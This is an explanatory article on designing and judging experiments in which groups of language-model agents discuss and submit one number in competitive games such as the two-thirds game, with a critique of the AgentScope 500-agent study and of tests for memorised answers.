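# Groups of language-model agents that must submit one number in a competitive game: how they behave and how to test them

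## What the agents are asked to do

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. Researchers turn one into an agent by giving it a role, a goal and a running record of what has happened, and asking it for messages and choices. Many experiments with agents borrow their games from economics, where the rules are exact, the results are numbers, and there are decades of data on human players for comparison. In one family of these games, several agents form a group, talk, and must submit a single number that competes with the numbers of other groups. A committee that has to settle on one bid for a contract is in much the same position. The members have to outguess their rivals while also reaching a decision with each other.

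### One round from start to finish

A round begins with the rules, which can be very short. In *Very Large-Scale Multi-Agent Simulation in AgentScope*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave their agents a prompt (the text a model reads before it answers) of about ten lines. It set out these rules: there are three groups, each player reports a number from 0 to 100, each group's number is the average of its members' numbers, and the group closest to two thirds of the average of all the groups' numbers wins. The prompt also included the agent's group and an instruction to think step by step.

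Each agent next gives a number privately to the experimenter. This is best done before the agent receives any message from another member, because afterwards the experimenter can't separate the agent's own reasoning from what it picked up from the others. Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used the same logic in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, with 72 human players in teams of two. Each player wrote down a suggested number and one message to persuade their teammate, and only then read what the teammate had written.

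The members of each group then exchange messages before their number is final. In this discussion, each member may send a single message, as in Wang and colleagues' teams, or they may argue over many turns. Afterward, the experimenter may ask each member for a second private number.

The group must then produce one number that counts as its move, called the group number. The combining rule is the procedure that turns members' numbers or votes into the group number. Pan and colleagues took the mean. Wang and colleagues had both teammates enter a final number and let the computer pick one at random. A combining rule could also take the median or require everyone to agree.

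Last, the experimenter announces the result. Pan and colleagues told every agent the winning target and all three groups' numbers before starting the next round, so that the agents could adjust.

For example, three members of group A privately favour 50, 33 and 22, then talk and settle on 22. Group B submits 30 and group C submits 40. The average of the three group numbers is 30.7, and two thirds of that is 20.4. Group A wins because its number is closest.

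### The two-thirds game

The contest in this example is the two-thirds game, which is won by whoever names the number closest to two thirds of the average of all numbers named. Economists also call it the beauty contest, after the newspaper competitions John Maynard Keynes described, in which readers try to pick the face that other readers will prefer. The classic experiment is Nagel (1995), *Unraveling in Guessing Games*. Nagel seated 15 to 18 students far apart in a classroom, had each write down a number from 0 to 100, and paid the winner 20 German marks. Players who tied split the prize, and everyone else got nothing. The students played individually and could not talk, so the experiment is evidence only about the guessing problem.

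If the other players pick at random, their numbers will average about 50, so a player should name two thirds of that, or 33.3. If the others have worked this out too, their average will be about 33.3, and the player should name 22.2. One more step of this reasoning gives 14.8, and another gives 9.9. A player's level of reasoning is the number of these steps it takes before choosing. A player at level 0 does not think about the others at all. In general, a player at level *n* names 50 × (2/3)ⁿ.

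Real choices cluster roughly around these values. Nearly half of the first-round numbers in Nagel's two-thirds game were near level 1 or level 2, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or beyond. The starting point of 50 is partly a convention, though. Wang and colleagues had research assistants read their players' messages for signs of what each writer expected non-strategic players to choose. They found such signs in 35 of 72 cases. The average expectation was 57.6, and only 13 of the 35 were exactly 50. A player who starts from 57.6 and takes one step chooses 38.4, so a number is weak evidence of how a player reasoned unless the player also explains its choice.

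Taken far enough, the steps lead to 0, and everyone naming 0 is the game's equilibrium: a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. To see why no higher number will do, suppose everybody names 30. The target is then 20, and a player who drops to 25 is closer to it than all the rest and takes the whole prize. The same trick works against any common number above 0. If the players name different numbers, whoever named the highest could improve its chances by coming down. Once everyone is at 0, a player who moves only moves away from the target. (Rules that allow only whole numbers add a second equilibrium, everyone naming 1, if there are at least four players. With three, a player who drops from 1 to 0 wins alone.)

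Players can also reach 0 by repeatedly ruling out numbers that are too high, which is easy to confuse with levels of reasoning. No average can exceed 100, so no target can exceed 66.7, and naming a higher number makes no sense. If every player sees this, no target can exceed 44.4, and so on down to 0. This argument starts from 100 and assumes that everyone is rational, whereas levels of reasoning start from 50 and depend on a guess about how the others behave. Nagel checked whether the students' numbers fitted a sequence starting at 100 and concluded that 100 was not a plausible starting point for most of them.

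### Why 0 can lose

An equilibrium is a good choice for a player whose opponents are also playing it, but it can lose otherwise. In the example, if group A reasons all the way to the equilibrium and submits 0 while B still submits 30 and C still submits 40, the average falls to 23.3 and the target to 15.6. Group B is then 14.4 away from the target and group A is 15.6 away, so B beats A.

In Nagel's two-thirds game, people's average first-round number was 36.7, which puts the target near 24.5. Nobody chose 0, and anyone who had would have lost to a player at level 2. ChessBase's *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest* lists an internet version of the game with almost the same target, 24.13. People with more time choose lower numbers, but still don't go all the way to 0. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) compares three contests that newspapers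 and a magazine in Britain, Spain and Germany ran for their readers, with some 7,900 entries in all. The winning numbers were 13, 16.99 and 14.7.

Some of those readers had found the equilibrium but chose not to play it. Nagel and colleagues drew 50 comments whose writers described the full reasoning down to 0. Twenty-nine of the 50 still chose a higher number, and the other 21 chose a number between 0 and 1. The 21 predicted other people's choices less well than the 29 did. A low number from an agent calls for the same caution. The agent may have carefully predicted that its rivals will go low as well, or it may have given the equilibrium answer against opponents who don't know it. If every group consists of copies of one model and they all reason down to 0, then 0 is right, and they share the prize.

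The number of competitors also matters, more than the usual description of the game suggests. With two groups, the lower number always wins, so 0 can never lose and neither group needs to guess what the other will do. A test of strategic thinking therefore needs at least three groups. With three, each group's number makes up a third of the average, so it also moves the target. If the two rivals average 50, the number that hits the target is 28.6, not 33.3, because 28.6 is two thirds of the average of 28.6, 50 and 50. Nagel noted this effect but could ignore it because one student among 15 or more hardly moves the average. With three groups, the effect is too large to ignore. If the rivals instead average 28.6, the same calculation gives 16.3, which the standard formula would place closer to level 3 than to level 2.

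### Three interests

So far each group has behaved like a single player, but its members may want different things. The standard way to distinguish their interests comes from *Intergroup Conflict* (Bornstein, 2002), which describes a family of "team games" in which the rational choices for an individual, for a group and for everybody together can conflict. The individual interest is what is best for one member, the group interest is what is best for that member's group, and the collective interest is what is best for all the groups combined.

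The best-known of these games is the intergroup prisoner's dilemma. Goren and Bornstein (2000), in *The Effects of Intragroup Communication on Intergroup Cooperation*, played it with two rival teams of three students, each of whom could keep a small sum or give it up for the team's effort against the other team. Three conditions define the game:

- A member always earns more by keeping the money, whatever the other five do.
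- Every member of a team is better off if the whole team contributes than if none of it does.
- All six are better off if nobody contributes than if everybody does, because the two efforts cancel out.

The first two conditions together tempt members to free-ride, sharing in the group's gain while leaving others to contribute. *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* describes a version with teams of six in which a player who kept a stake of 2 euros always ended up exactly 2 euros ahead of teammates who had put theirs in. *Strategic Self-Regulation in Groups* gives the everyday example of a team member who wants a joint project to succeed but is still tempted to take the afternoon off.

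Extending the example of that afternoon shows how all three interests can conflict. Two sales departments of one firm each share their commission equally among their own staff, and the department that sells more gets a prize. On Friday, a saleswoman has three ways to spend her last hours. She can serve her individual interest by going home, since she will still draw her share of whatever her colleagues earn. She can serve her group by persuading the other department's customers to switch, which costs that department as much as hers gains. Or she can serve the two departments together by repairing the faulty order form they both use, which raises everyone's commission but doesn't increase her department's lead.

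In the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, a player can either keep their money or contribute it, and neither choice reveals the player's motive. Keeping the money is the selfish choice, but it is also what everyone would do if the two teams made peace. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, point out that contributing is just as ambiguous, since it both helps the player's own team and harms the other.

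The plain two-thirds game has the opposite weakness. If the members of the winning group split a fixed prize equally, their interests don't conflict, because whatever is good for the group is good for each member. The groups' winnings also always add up to the same sum. Naming a number doesn't reduce an agent's payoff, and neither does writing a long, helpful message, unless the rules charge for it. An experimenter who wants to see free-riding has to attach a private cost or gain to what a member does.

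### Agreement, quality and interest

When a group submits a number, one can ask whether its members agreed on it, whether it was a good number, and whose interest it served. The answers are independent. Suppose again that the rivals submit 30 and 40. If three members hold out for 0, 20 and 40 and the combining rule is the mean, their group number is 20, which hits the target exactly even though they never agreed. A high win rate is therefore no evidence that agents can reach agreement. Three members who agree at once on 0 lose, so smooth agreement is no evidence of good judgement. It is no evidence of loyalty either, because a member who argues for 20 may want the group to win or may have been promised a private reward if the group number is 20, and the number is the same in both cases.

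To study all three questions together, a test needs discussion, one binding number per group, and rival groups. Without discussion, members can come to resemble one another only by reading the same results or by reasoning alike. If the number is not binding, members who disagree can act separately and don't have to settle their disagreement. Without rivals, the group includes every player, so its interest can't differ from the collective interest. Research on people suggests that these features may also change behaviour. The review *Beyond the Group Mind* (2003) pooled earlier experiments on the tendency of groups to compete harder against each other than individuals do. The gap was larger when members made one group decision instead of separate ones, and when the players could communicate freely. These findings may not apply to language models.

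Few experiments have rival groups of language-model agents discuss and agree on one number. Goren and Bornstein's students competed in teams and talked before each of 60 rounds, but each member decided alone whether to contribute, so the teams didn't have to agree on anything. Wang and colleagues' experiment comes closer because it has rival teams whose members send messages, and one number counts for each team. But the discussion is a single exchange of messages, a random draw rather than agreement determines the number, and the players are human. Pan and colleagues used rival groups of language models, but they took the mean of the members' numbers as each group's number and reported no discussion among the members.

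## Choosing payoffs that make the behaviour visible

To show free-riding or loyalty, an experiment needs payoffs that give the agents a reason for such behaviour, as well as rival groups, discussion and one binding number. If helping the group doesn't lower a member's own payoff, a selfish member will help as readily as a devoted one, and their choices will look the same.

Recent evidence suggests that giving agents a stake of their own matters a great deal with language models. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, put agents into groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. Each agent then divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. In the first version of the task, the agent itself got nothing whatever it did. In the second, it could keep points for itself. Twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models clearly favoured their own group in the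 first version when they knew only the recipients' group labels. The typical gap between the two recipients was about 6 points, and it shrank to about 2 once the agents could keep points. For GPT-5.6 Terra, it fell from 9.6 to 2.3. Rewording the prompt also moved the results of the first version by 3 to 5 points. Some of the newest models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5) split the points evenly in the first version.

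If helping Blue doesn't lower a model's own payoff, the game mostly measures how the model acts when told it belongs to Blue. To learn what the model would give up for Blue, the experimenter has to make helping Blue reduce that payoff.

An agent can't spend its points, so payoffs influence it only through the prompt, and the wording of its goal can outweigh them. An agent is just following instructions if it gives everything to the group after being told to maximise the group's earnings, or keeps its points after being told to maximise its own. Goren and Bornstein gave their students a table of payoffs, did not tell them to maximise their earnings, and never mentioned cooperation or defection. An agent usually needs some goal, though, and probably no wording of it is neutral. The practical solution is to use the same wording throughout and change only the payoffs, so that any change in behaviour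 comes from the payoffs.

### A shared prize: the two-thirds game

If one group submits *x* and the other two groups' numbers sum to *S*, the average is (*x* + *S*)/3 and the target is 2/9 × (*x* + *S*), so each group's own number has a weight of 2/9 in the target. A group hits the target exactly when *x* = 2/9 × (*x* + *S*), or *x* = 2*S*/7. If its rivals average 50, *S* is 100 and *x* is the 28.6 mentioned earlier.

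A group can win without hitting the target. If the rivals name 60 and 40, any number above 8 and below 40 wins. (At 8 the target is 24, which is 16 away from both 8 and 40.) If both rivals name 50, every number below 50 wins, including 0. In either case, a group that worked out 28.6, the number that hits the target, gets the same prize as one that guessed 15, so winning is weak evidence of how well a group predicted its rivals. An experimenter who cares about prediction should record each group's distance from the target or base its pay on that distance.

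With two groups, the lower number always wins because the target, two thirds of the average, is below the midpoint of the two numbers. People often miss that 0 therefore can't lose. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play two such contests, one with a target of two thirds of the average and one with half. Only 6 students chose 0 in both, and another 10 chose it in one. The two-group game is still a reasonable test of whether a player can spot a choice that never loses.

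As long as the winning members share a fixed prize equally, the game can't show free-riding or a sacrifice of the collective outcome, because nobody pays towards the win and the groups' total winnings never change. Barak and Costa-Gomes make much the same point about their three-player version, in which tied players split a £3 prize, saying that coordination brings no individual or collective benefit. That is slightly too strong for individuals, because two players can coordinate against the third. If C names 28 and A names 100, B can win by naming the resulting target, 36.6, and share the money with A. C loses whatever A and B gain, so the three players together are no better off.

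Players may still talk about cooperation in this game. When the students played against two language models, 11 of them chose 0, and 4 of those 11 said they expected the models to cooperate so that everyone would share the prize. The same caution applies to what agents say about cooperation. Pan and colleagues' prompt for the game between groups specifies a winner but includes no prize or private cost, so an agent that says it wants to help its group gives up nothing by saying so.

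The game is much better suited to questions about reasoning and learning. *The Decision Maker Matters* (Kocher and Sutter, 2005) used a game of this type to compare individuals with small groups. The groups were no smarter to begin with, but they learned faster and significantly outperformed individuals when the two competed.

A fixed prize can produce a collective loss if competing for it costs something. *Hierarchical Prisoner's Dilemma in Hierarchical Public-Goods Game* (2016) analyses two groups that spend money to win shares of a fixed resource. If the groups are the same size, each one's share of the resource equals its share of the total spending. For a resource worth 100, each group spends 25 and receives 50 in equilibrium, a net gain of 25. If they had agreed to spend nothing, each would have gained 50. An experimenter could create a similar loss in the two-thirds game by charging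 for messages or for extra time to think.

### Private gifts: a contribution game

The experimenter can make free-riding possible by building the group number from members' private contributions. Suppose there are three groups of three, and each member has ten tokens. Each member privately decides how many tokens to contribute, and the group number is the total contributed, from 0 to 30. Members earn 1 point for each token they keep. Each token contributed adds 0.5 points to the score of every member of the group, including the contributor, and takes *h* points in total from the rival groups.

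Giving one token then has these effects:

- The giver loses 1 and gets back 0.5, a net loss of 0.5.
- The giver's group loses 1 and gets back 1.5, a net gain of 0.5.
- All the groups together gain 0.5 − *h*.

The first two effects create the temptation to free-ride, and they depend on the 0.5. If a gift returned more than 1 point to each member, the giver would profit, so a selfish agent would give. If it returned less than a third of a point to each member, the group would lose by it. This lower limit depends on the size of the group. In a group of two, a gift that returns 0.5 to each member returns exactly 1 in total, so the group gains nothing. An experimenter who compares groups of different sizes has to recalculate the return for each size, or the temptation will change too.

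*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses a repeated version with a single group of three language-model agents. The prompts include the rules, worked examples of the payoffs and the full history of play. The worked examples are a sensible precaution because an agent that misreads the payoffs can look just like a free-rider.

When *h* is 0, giving benefits both the agent's group and the nine agents as a whole. If all nine give all their tokens, each earns 15 points, compared with 10 if nobody gives. But an agent that keeps its ten tokens while its two teammates give theirs earns 20. Its free-riding lowers its group's total by 5 points and doesn't help anyone outside the group, so an agent that understands the rules has only a selfish reason to keep its tokens.

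When *h* is 2, a gift still earns the giver's group 0.5 points, but it lowers the total across all groups by 1.5 points. If everyone gives everything, each agent gains 15 points from its own group's gifts and loses 20 from the other groups' gifts, ending at −5. (Agents would need some starting points to lose.) Every agent would have been better off if all had kept their tokens. An agent that keeps its ten tokens saves the other groups 20 points, so free-riding improves the collective outcome. The game is an intergroup prisoner's dilemma whenever *h* is above 0.5, and the agent's motive is just as hard to infer.

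Goren and Bornstein faced this ambiguity with their students and used the pattern of giving over time to resolve it. They expected giving to decline gradually if selfish players learned separately that it doesn't pay, and to end abruptly on both sides if the teams reached a truce. Without discussion, students gave 25% of the time on average, and the rate drifted downwards. With discussion, they gave 63% of the time on average, but both teams eventually stopped giving in four of the ten sessions and approached full giving in three.

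A more direct method is to change only *h*. The experimenter can run the same agent at *h* = 0 and at *h* = 2, in separate conversations so that one answer doesn't influence the other. An agent that keeps its tokens both times is free-riding. If it gives at 0 and keeps at 2, it is taking the rivals' losses into account, and if it gives both times, it is putting its group ahead of them. An agent that gives only at 2 seems to want the rivals to lose. Most agents will probably give part of their tokens, so the useful measure is how much the gift changes between the two games.

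*Parochial cooperation in nested intergroup dilemmas is reduced when it harms out-groups* reports experiments of this kind on people. They cooperated less for their own group's benefit when doing so harmed other groups, and there was no evidence that they wanted to maximise their group's lead. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) varies the harm for language-model agents. Each agent picks a column from a payoff table, and depending on the table, the other group loses more than the agent's own group gains (4 against 2, for example), the same amount, or less. But the agent is dividing rewards between two recipients and gives up nothing of its own, so it has no opportunity to free-ride.

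Another approach is to offer a separate option for each motive, as Aaldering and Böhm (2020), in *Parochial Versus Universal Cooperation*, did with groups of four American Democrats and four Republicans. A player could keep a unit of money or put it into one of three pools:

- One pool paid 0.4 to every member of both groups.
- One paid 0.5 to each member of the player's own group.
- One paid 0.5 to each member of the player's own group and took 0.25 from each member of the other.

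Other players were given an older version of the game, without the pool that benefits both groups, and put more into the pool that helps only their own group. Some of the apparent loyalty to one's own group in the older game is therefore probably goodwill towards everyone, which players had no better way to act on. The contribution game at *h* = 2 has the same weakness, because an agent that wants to help both sides can only keep its tokens.

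Adding a prize for the group with the highest number can remove the temptation that the experimenter wants to study. Suppose the three groups are tied at 20 and the winning members share a prize of 30 points equally. In the tie, each agent would get 3.3 points. By giving one more token, an agent loses 0.5 points but raises its share of the prize to 10, so even a selfish agent should give. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* reports that competition between groups sharply increased giving among people, and explains that it can remove the dilemma by aligning individual and group interests. Giving is then useless as evidence of loyalty, because it also serves the agent's own interest. With a fixed *h*, an agent loses 0.5 points for each token it gives, whatever the others do.

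### Taking from a common pool: an extraction game

In the contribution game, the members don't have to agree on a number, because the group's number comes from their separate contributions. An extraction game can require one binding number from each group and still set the group's interest against the interest of all the groups together. For example, when three fishing crews share a lake, every net a crew adds reduces the catch in all the other nets. In the game, each of three groups names a number *x* and earns *x* × (120 − total), where the total is the sum of all three numbers.

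If the other two groups' numbers sum to *R*, a group earns *x* × (120 − *R* − *x*). Its earnings are largest when *x* is half of 120 − *R*. At the equilibrium, all three groups make this best reply to each other, so *x* = (120 − 2*x*)/2, which gives *x* = 30. The total is 90, and each group earns 30 × 30 = 900.

All the groups could earn more. If their numbers add up to T, their combined earnings are T × (120 − T), which is largest when T is 60. If each group names 20, each earns 20 × 60 = 1,200.

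But if a group's rivals both name 20, its best reply is 40, which brings the total to 80 and earns it 40 × 40 = 1,600. Each rival earns 20 × 40 = 800. Compared with all three naming 20, the group gains 400 and its rivals lose 800 between them. If all three groups name 40, the total reaches 120 and nobody earns anything.

The experimenter can estimate how much a group cares about its rivals. Suppose both rivals are computer programs that always name 20, the group knows this, and its agents believe that the points matter to the rivals. A group that values each of its rivals' points at *w* of its own should name 40 − 20*w*, which is 40 if it doesn't care about their points and 20 if it cares about them as much as its own. Naming 30 would suggest that it values them at half, but 30 is also the textbook equilibrium, and an agent may have repeated it without considering what the rivals were doing.

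How many points a group gives up by holding back also depends on what its rivals do. Against rivals who name 20, a group that names 20 instead of 40 gives up 400 points and saves the others 800. Against rivals who name 30, its best reply is 30, and naming 20 instead gives up only 100 points while the rivals gain 600. Over many rounds, a group may hold back for selfish reasons, to stop its rivals from retaliating. A single round, or rivals that never react, removes that motive.

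Economists know this as a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) includes a prompt for a version with two oil producers, where the price is 30 minus the total number of barrels and each barrel costs $6 to produce. In equilibrium, each producer makes 8 barrels and earns $64, but each would earn $72 if both made 6. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) found that output stayed below the equilibrium in a related market with language-model firms.

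The market story, however, involves people outside the game. When oil producers hold back, their customers pay more, so an agent might produce more out of concern for the customers or for competition law. In a story about a lake, concern for the fish might similarly affect an agent's choice. A plain description of the points is less likely to raise such concerns.

### What a binding number rules out

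Suppose the three members of each group share their earnings equally, so each gets 300 when the group earns 900 and 533 when it earns 1,600. As with the shared prize, the rules make free-riding impossible, so an experimenter who observes none has learned nothing about the agents. But equal shares make the discussion easier to interpret, because a member who argues for 20 while the others want 40 can't be seeking a larger share of the points for itself.

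If each of the nine agents names its own amount and keeps what that amount earns, free-riding returns, but the members of a group no longer have anything to agree on. At the equilibrium, each agent names 12, the total rises to 108, and each group earns 432 instead of 900.

To study agreement and free-riding together, an experimenter can keep the binding number and add a private decision before it. For example, each of three members could choose whether to pay 60 points for a chore that adds 90 to the group's earnings. The 90 points are shared equally, so a member who does the chore gets back 30 and loses 30 overall, while the group gains 30. The chore must cost more than a third of what it brings in, but less than all of it, so that members are tempted to skip it even though it benefits the group. Members who have just watched a teammate shirk may argue differently, so some groups should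 play without the chore for comparison.

| Question | Game that can answer it | What to look at |
|---|---|---|
| Can a group predict its rivals? | Two-thirds game with at least three groups | Distance from the target |
| Can it spot a choice that never loses? | Two-thirds game with two groups | Whether it names 0 |
| Do members free-ride? | Contribution game with *h* = 0 | Tokens they keep |
| Do members care about the harm to rivals? | Contribution game at *h* = 0 and *h* = 2 | How much their gifts change |
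| Does a group hold back for the sake of the others? | One round of the extraction game against known numbers | How far it stays below its best reply |
| Can members agree on one number? | Two-thirds or extraction game with a binding number | Whether they settle on the same number |
| Do members who must agree also free-ride? | Extraction game with a private chore first | Who pays for the chore |

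## Judging a published experiment: three groups of 500 agents

Pan and colleagues ran their contest between groups in 2024 to demonstrate AgentScope, software that can run very large numbers of agents at once. The models they used are several generations old, so the results are now of historical interest. They are still worth examining because the agents appear to work as a team, but the experiment can't rule out simpler explanations.

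### What the agents did and wrote

Each group had 500 agents running on one model. Group 1 ran on Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x22B (which Pan and colleagues call MistralAI-8x22B), group 2 on Alibaba's Qwen2-72B and group 3 on Meta's Llama3-70B. Each group's number was the mean of its 500 agents' numbers, and every agent saw the results before the next round.

By the second round, the numbers within each group had fallen into a narrow range, although some Mixtral agents named larger numbers than the rest. Pan and colleagues concluded that agents choose numbers to benefit their own group and can act "to help achieve a collective goal".

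The paper supports this with three written answers, one from each group. The three agents who wrote them had just read the same announcement, apparently after the first round. Group 1 had submitted 39.36, group 2 21.14 and group 3 40.75. The target was 22.50, so group 2 had won.

The Llama agent in group 3 sounds the most like a team player. It recalled naming 64, wrote "I contributed to my group's high average", said its group should get closer to the target, and then named 20. The Mixtral agent in group 1 wrote that the group should cooperate to keep its average below the others'. It suggested "communicating with your group members and agreeing on a collective decision", but Pan and colleagues report no such communication, and the agent named 22.5, the previous target.

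The Qwen agent, whose group had just won, did not mention that it belonged to group 2. It wrote about what "players" would do next and named 19, so its answer could have come from someone playing alone.

Two of the three examples express concern for the group, but the agents gave up nothing by expressing it, and under the rules they could win only through their group. A single agent could also do little for its group. One member in 500 can move the mean by at most 0.2, and only by switching from 0 to 100. If the Llama agent had named 20 instead of 64 in the earlier round, group 3 would have submitted 40.66 instead of 40.75. The target would have moved even less, since each group's number has a weight of only 2/9 in it. An agent that cared nothing for its group could have named any number with almost no effect on the result.

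The three agents also didn't predict their rivals very well. All three expected the other groups to adjust but stayed close to the old target themselves. If every member had copied its own group's example, the group numbers would have been 22.5, 19 and 20, and the new target would have been 13.7.

### Agents also converged without a group

Pan and colleagues ran an individual version of the game on the same three models, again with 500 agents on each. In the first round, the Llama agents named numbers around 33, the Mixtral agents consistently named 0, and most of the Qwen agents named numbers spread between 0 and 50. Before each later round, the agents learned the previous winning number. Most then named a number close to it, and about 60% went below it. By the fifth and last round, almost all of them named numbers near 0.

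One agent's answer shows how strong the announced number's influence was. The previous winning number was 15.90, and the agent calculated that the next one would probably be the same. It then invented a rule against repeating it and submitted 15.89.

These agents had no group to help, but their numbers still bunched together. The most likely explanation for both versions is that all the agents read the same announcement and started from it. Copies of one model also tend to respond to the same text in the same way, which would bring their numbers closer together. Neither explanation requires the agents to care about the group.

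The individual version is an imperfect control, however, because its players learned only the winning number, while the groups also learned what each group had submitted, and the rules in the prompt were different. If the numbers bunched more tightly in the groups, the extra information could be the reason. Kocher and Sutter found that human groups learn this game faster than individuals, but the members of those groups could talk to each other.

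### The missing controls

Four changes to the experiment would help to separate these explanations:

- The same agents could play alone with the same information. A single Llama agent would read that it is player 3, that it named 40.75 last time, and that its two rivals named 39.36 and 21.14. If it also names about 20, being in a group made no difference.
- Each group could contain all three models. In the original, every group was a different model, so nobody can tell whether its members agreed because they were teammates or because they were copies. If Llama agents in a mixed group stay closer to the Llama agents in rival groups than to their own teammates, the model is the better explanation.
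- Some agents could have a different goal. The experimenter could tell them that they win as individuals if their own number is closest to the target, whatever their group does. If they name the same numbers as before, those numbers are no evidence of a collective goal.
- The whole contest could run many times from a fresh start, to show how much the results vary by chance.

Mixing models might by itself change how fast a group converges. In simulations of the ordinary game, *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* varied the combination of agent types and found that mixing types with different strategies sped up convergence for all of them. A mixed group may therefore converge quickly because it is mixed, so the experimenter should compare it with an equally mixed set of agents that play for themselves.

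### Why 500 copies are not 500 observations

If the 500 agents in each group are copies of a model answering the same prompt in separate conversations, their average is a good estimate of how that model answers that prompt. But a slightly different prompt could have moved all 500 answers together, so the precision applies only to the prompt that was used.

Pan and colleagues have good evidence from the individual game that the prompt's wording affects the numbers agents choose. When they added an instruction to think step by step, the winning number among agents on Qwen2-72B fell from 33.70 to 12.76. In a game of several rounds, the average in round three was 35.30 with the basic prompt, 6.11 with the added instruction, and 1.55 when the prompt also stated that all players were rational. Adding thousands of copies with only one of these prompts would not have revealed how much the results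 depended on its wording.

From the second round on, the same announcement also influences every member of a group. If chance had produced different numbers in round one, the announced results would have been different, and the members would probably have named different numbers in round two.

A shared influence makes a sample less informative. By the standard formula, *n* answers that have a correlation of ρ with one another are equivalent to only *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent answers for estimating an average. With 500 answers and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 10. Doubling the group to 1,000 copies would hardly help, because the equivalent number can never rise above 1/ρ, which is 10 here. The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration. The true figure can't be estimated from a single run, because an influence that pushes all 500 answers up by the same amount doesn't change the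 differences between them.

Copies of a model are also a poor substitute for a varied population. Huang, Xie and colleagues found in *BehaviorBench* (2026) that leading general-purpose models underestimate how much people differ. Across nine tasks that involved predicting people's behaviour or traits, the spread of the models' answers ranged from 53% of the human spread for Claude Opus 5 to 70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The spread among copies also depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. When Pan and colleagues raised it from 0.05 to 1, the standard deviation of 1,000 Qwen agents' numbers rose from 6.5 to 8.2, while the average hardly changed.

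For a claim about how groups behave, the sample size is the number of groups. The experiment had three, each on a different model, and they played in the same contest and reacted to each other's numbers, so their results were not independent. The same 1,500 agents could have played 100 separate contests, each with three groups of five. That would give 100 independent results and let the experimenter vary the wording between contests. Each agent's choice would also matter, because a member of a group of five can move its group's mean by up to 20. Computing time was no obstacle, since 10,000 agents on Llama3-70B could finish a round of the individual game in 5.6 minutes on four machines.

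### Testing for memorised answers

The two-thirds game is famous, and its solution almost certainly appears many times in the models' training text. An agent can therefore name 0, or recite 33, 22 and 15, without working anything out. One Mixtral agent in the individual game first identified the "Two-Thirds of the Average Game" and said its equilibrium was 0, then gave a muddled argument and named 0.

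To see how much their agents relied on such knowledge, Pan and colleagues changed the multiplier. The winning number was 6.21 when the target was 1/2 of the average and 11.85 when it was 51/100 of the average. The change should barely affect the answer of a player who reasons from the rules, because two steps of reasoning from 50 lead to 12.5 with the first multiplier and 13.0 with the second. But the agents' average, which is the winning number divided by the multiplier, rose from 12.4 to 23.2. More of them named numbers around 50 when the multiplier was 51/100. One agent wrote that if everyone picked 51, then 51/100 of the average would still be 51, and it named 51.

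Pan and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt saying that the game was a variation of the famous one. With a multiplier of 51/100, the winning number dropped to 6.46, close to the result for 1/2. The added sentence didn't change the rules or the payoffs, so it seems to have worked by reminding the agents of something they had already learned.

The agents may have remembered the answer or the method, and only the method would help them in a game with a different answer. Pan and colleagues tried a game in which the target is 5 plus half the average. Its equilibrium is 10, because if everyone names 10, the target is 5 + 5. Some of the Qwen and Mixtral agents worked this out in the first round, which they couldn't have done by repeating the famous answer. But another agent correctly calculated the steps 30, 20 and 15, then wrote that games of this kind end at the lowest possible number,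 and named 0. Pan and colleagues say such mistakes were infrequent.

Memory may also explain why Mixtral agents named 0 in the first round when they played alone but averaged 39.36 in what appears to be the first round of the group version. Perhaps they didn't recognise the game once the rules mentioned groups. Pan and colleagues could have checked this by adding their sentence about the famous game to the group prompt.

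A new story can disguise the game without changing its mathematics. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) turned it into a television show in which contestants put up to 100 stones into a pot. In an 18-player game against students, the new story raised Claude Sonnet 4's average number only from 16.2 to 17.0 and GPT-4o's from 22.0 to 22.6, but it raised GPT-4o mini's from 22.2 to 29.0. Rewording the original rules with synonyms had an even larger effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose average fell from 14.9 to 7.5. Experimenters should therefore try several ordinary rewordings before attributing a change to the new story.

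Getting the same answers under a new story doesn't prove that the model worked them out, because a contest to come closest to two thirds of an average is easy to recognise whether the players use numbers or stones. Changing the story and the game's numbers together is a better test. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) includes templates for this, with stories about stock-market sentiment and the ratings of a new streaming show. The experimenter fills in the multiplier, the highest number allowed and the prize. If the highest number rises from 100 to 200, for instance, a player who starts at the midpoint and takes two steps should name 44 instead of 22.

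Some researchers think memory explains most of what models do in famous games. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) argues that models reach the textbook solution by retrieving and recombining what they have read, while people have to compute it with limited minds. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) looked for signs of this in six sizes of Qwen 2.5, the largest with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Much of the evidence comes from a repeated contribution game. The agents gave more when the game had no fixed end, as textbook theory predicts, but they kept giving in the last round even when the prompt made clear that it was the last. Teo concludes that a model retrieves a level of reasoning for a familiar type of game instead of working one out from the situation.

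That may well be true of these fairly small models, but some larger ones do react to the last round. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play ten-round cooperation games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Even this doesn't settle the matter, because textbooks also advise players to stop cooperating in the last round.

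### How newer models play alone

The way language models play this game has changed a lot in a short time. Barak and Costa-Gomes used ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 as opponents in their 2024 experiment, and both models chose 50. The human players expected the models to play more cleverly than that, and chose 23 on average against them, compared with 29 against other people.

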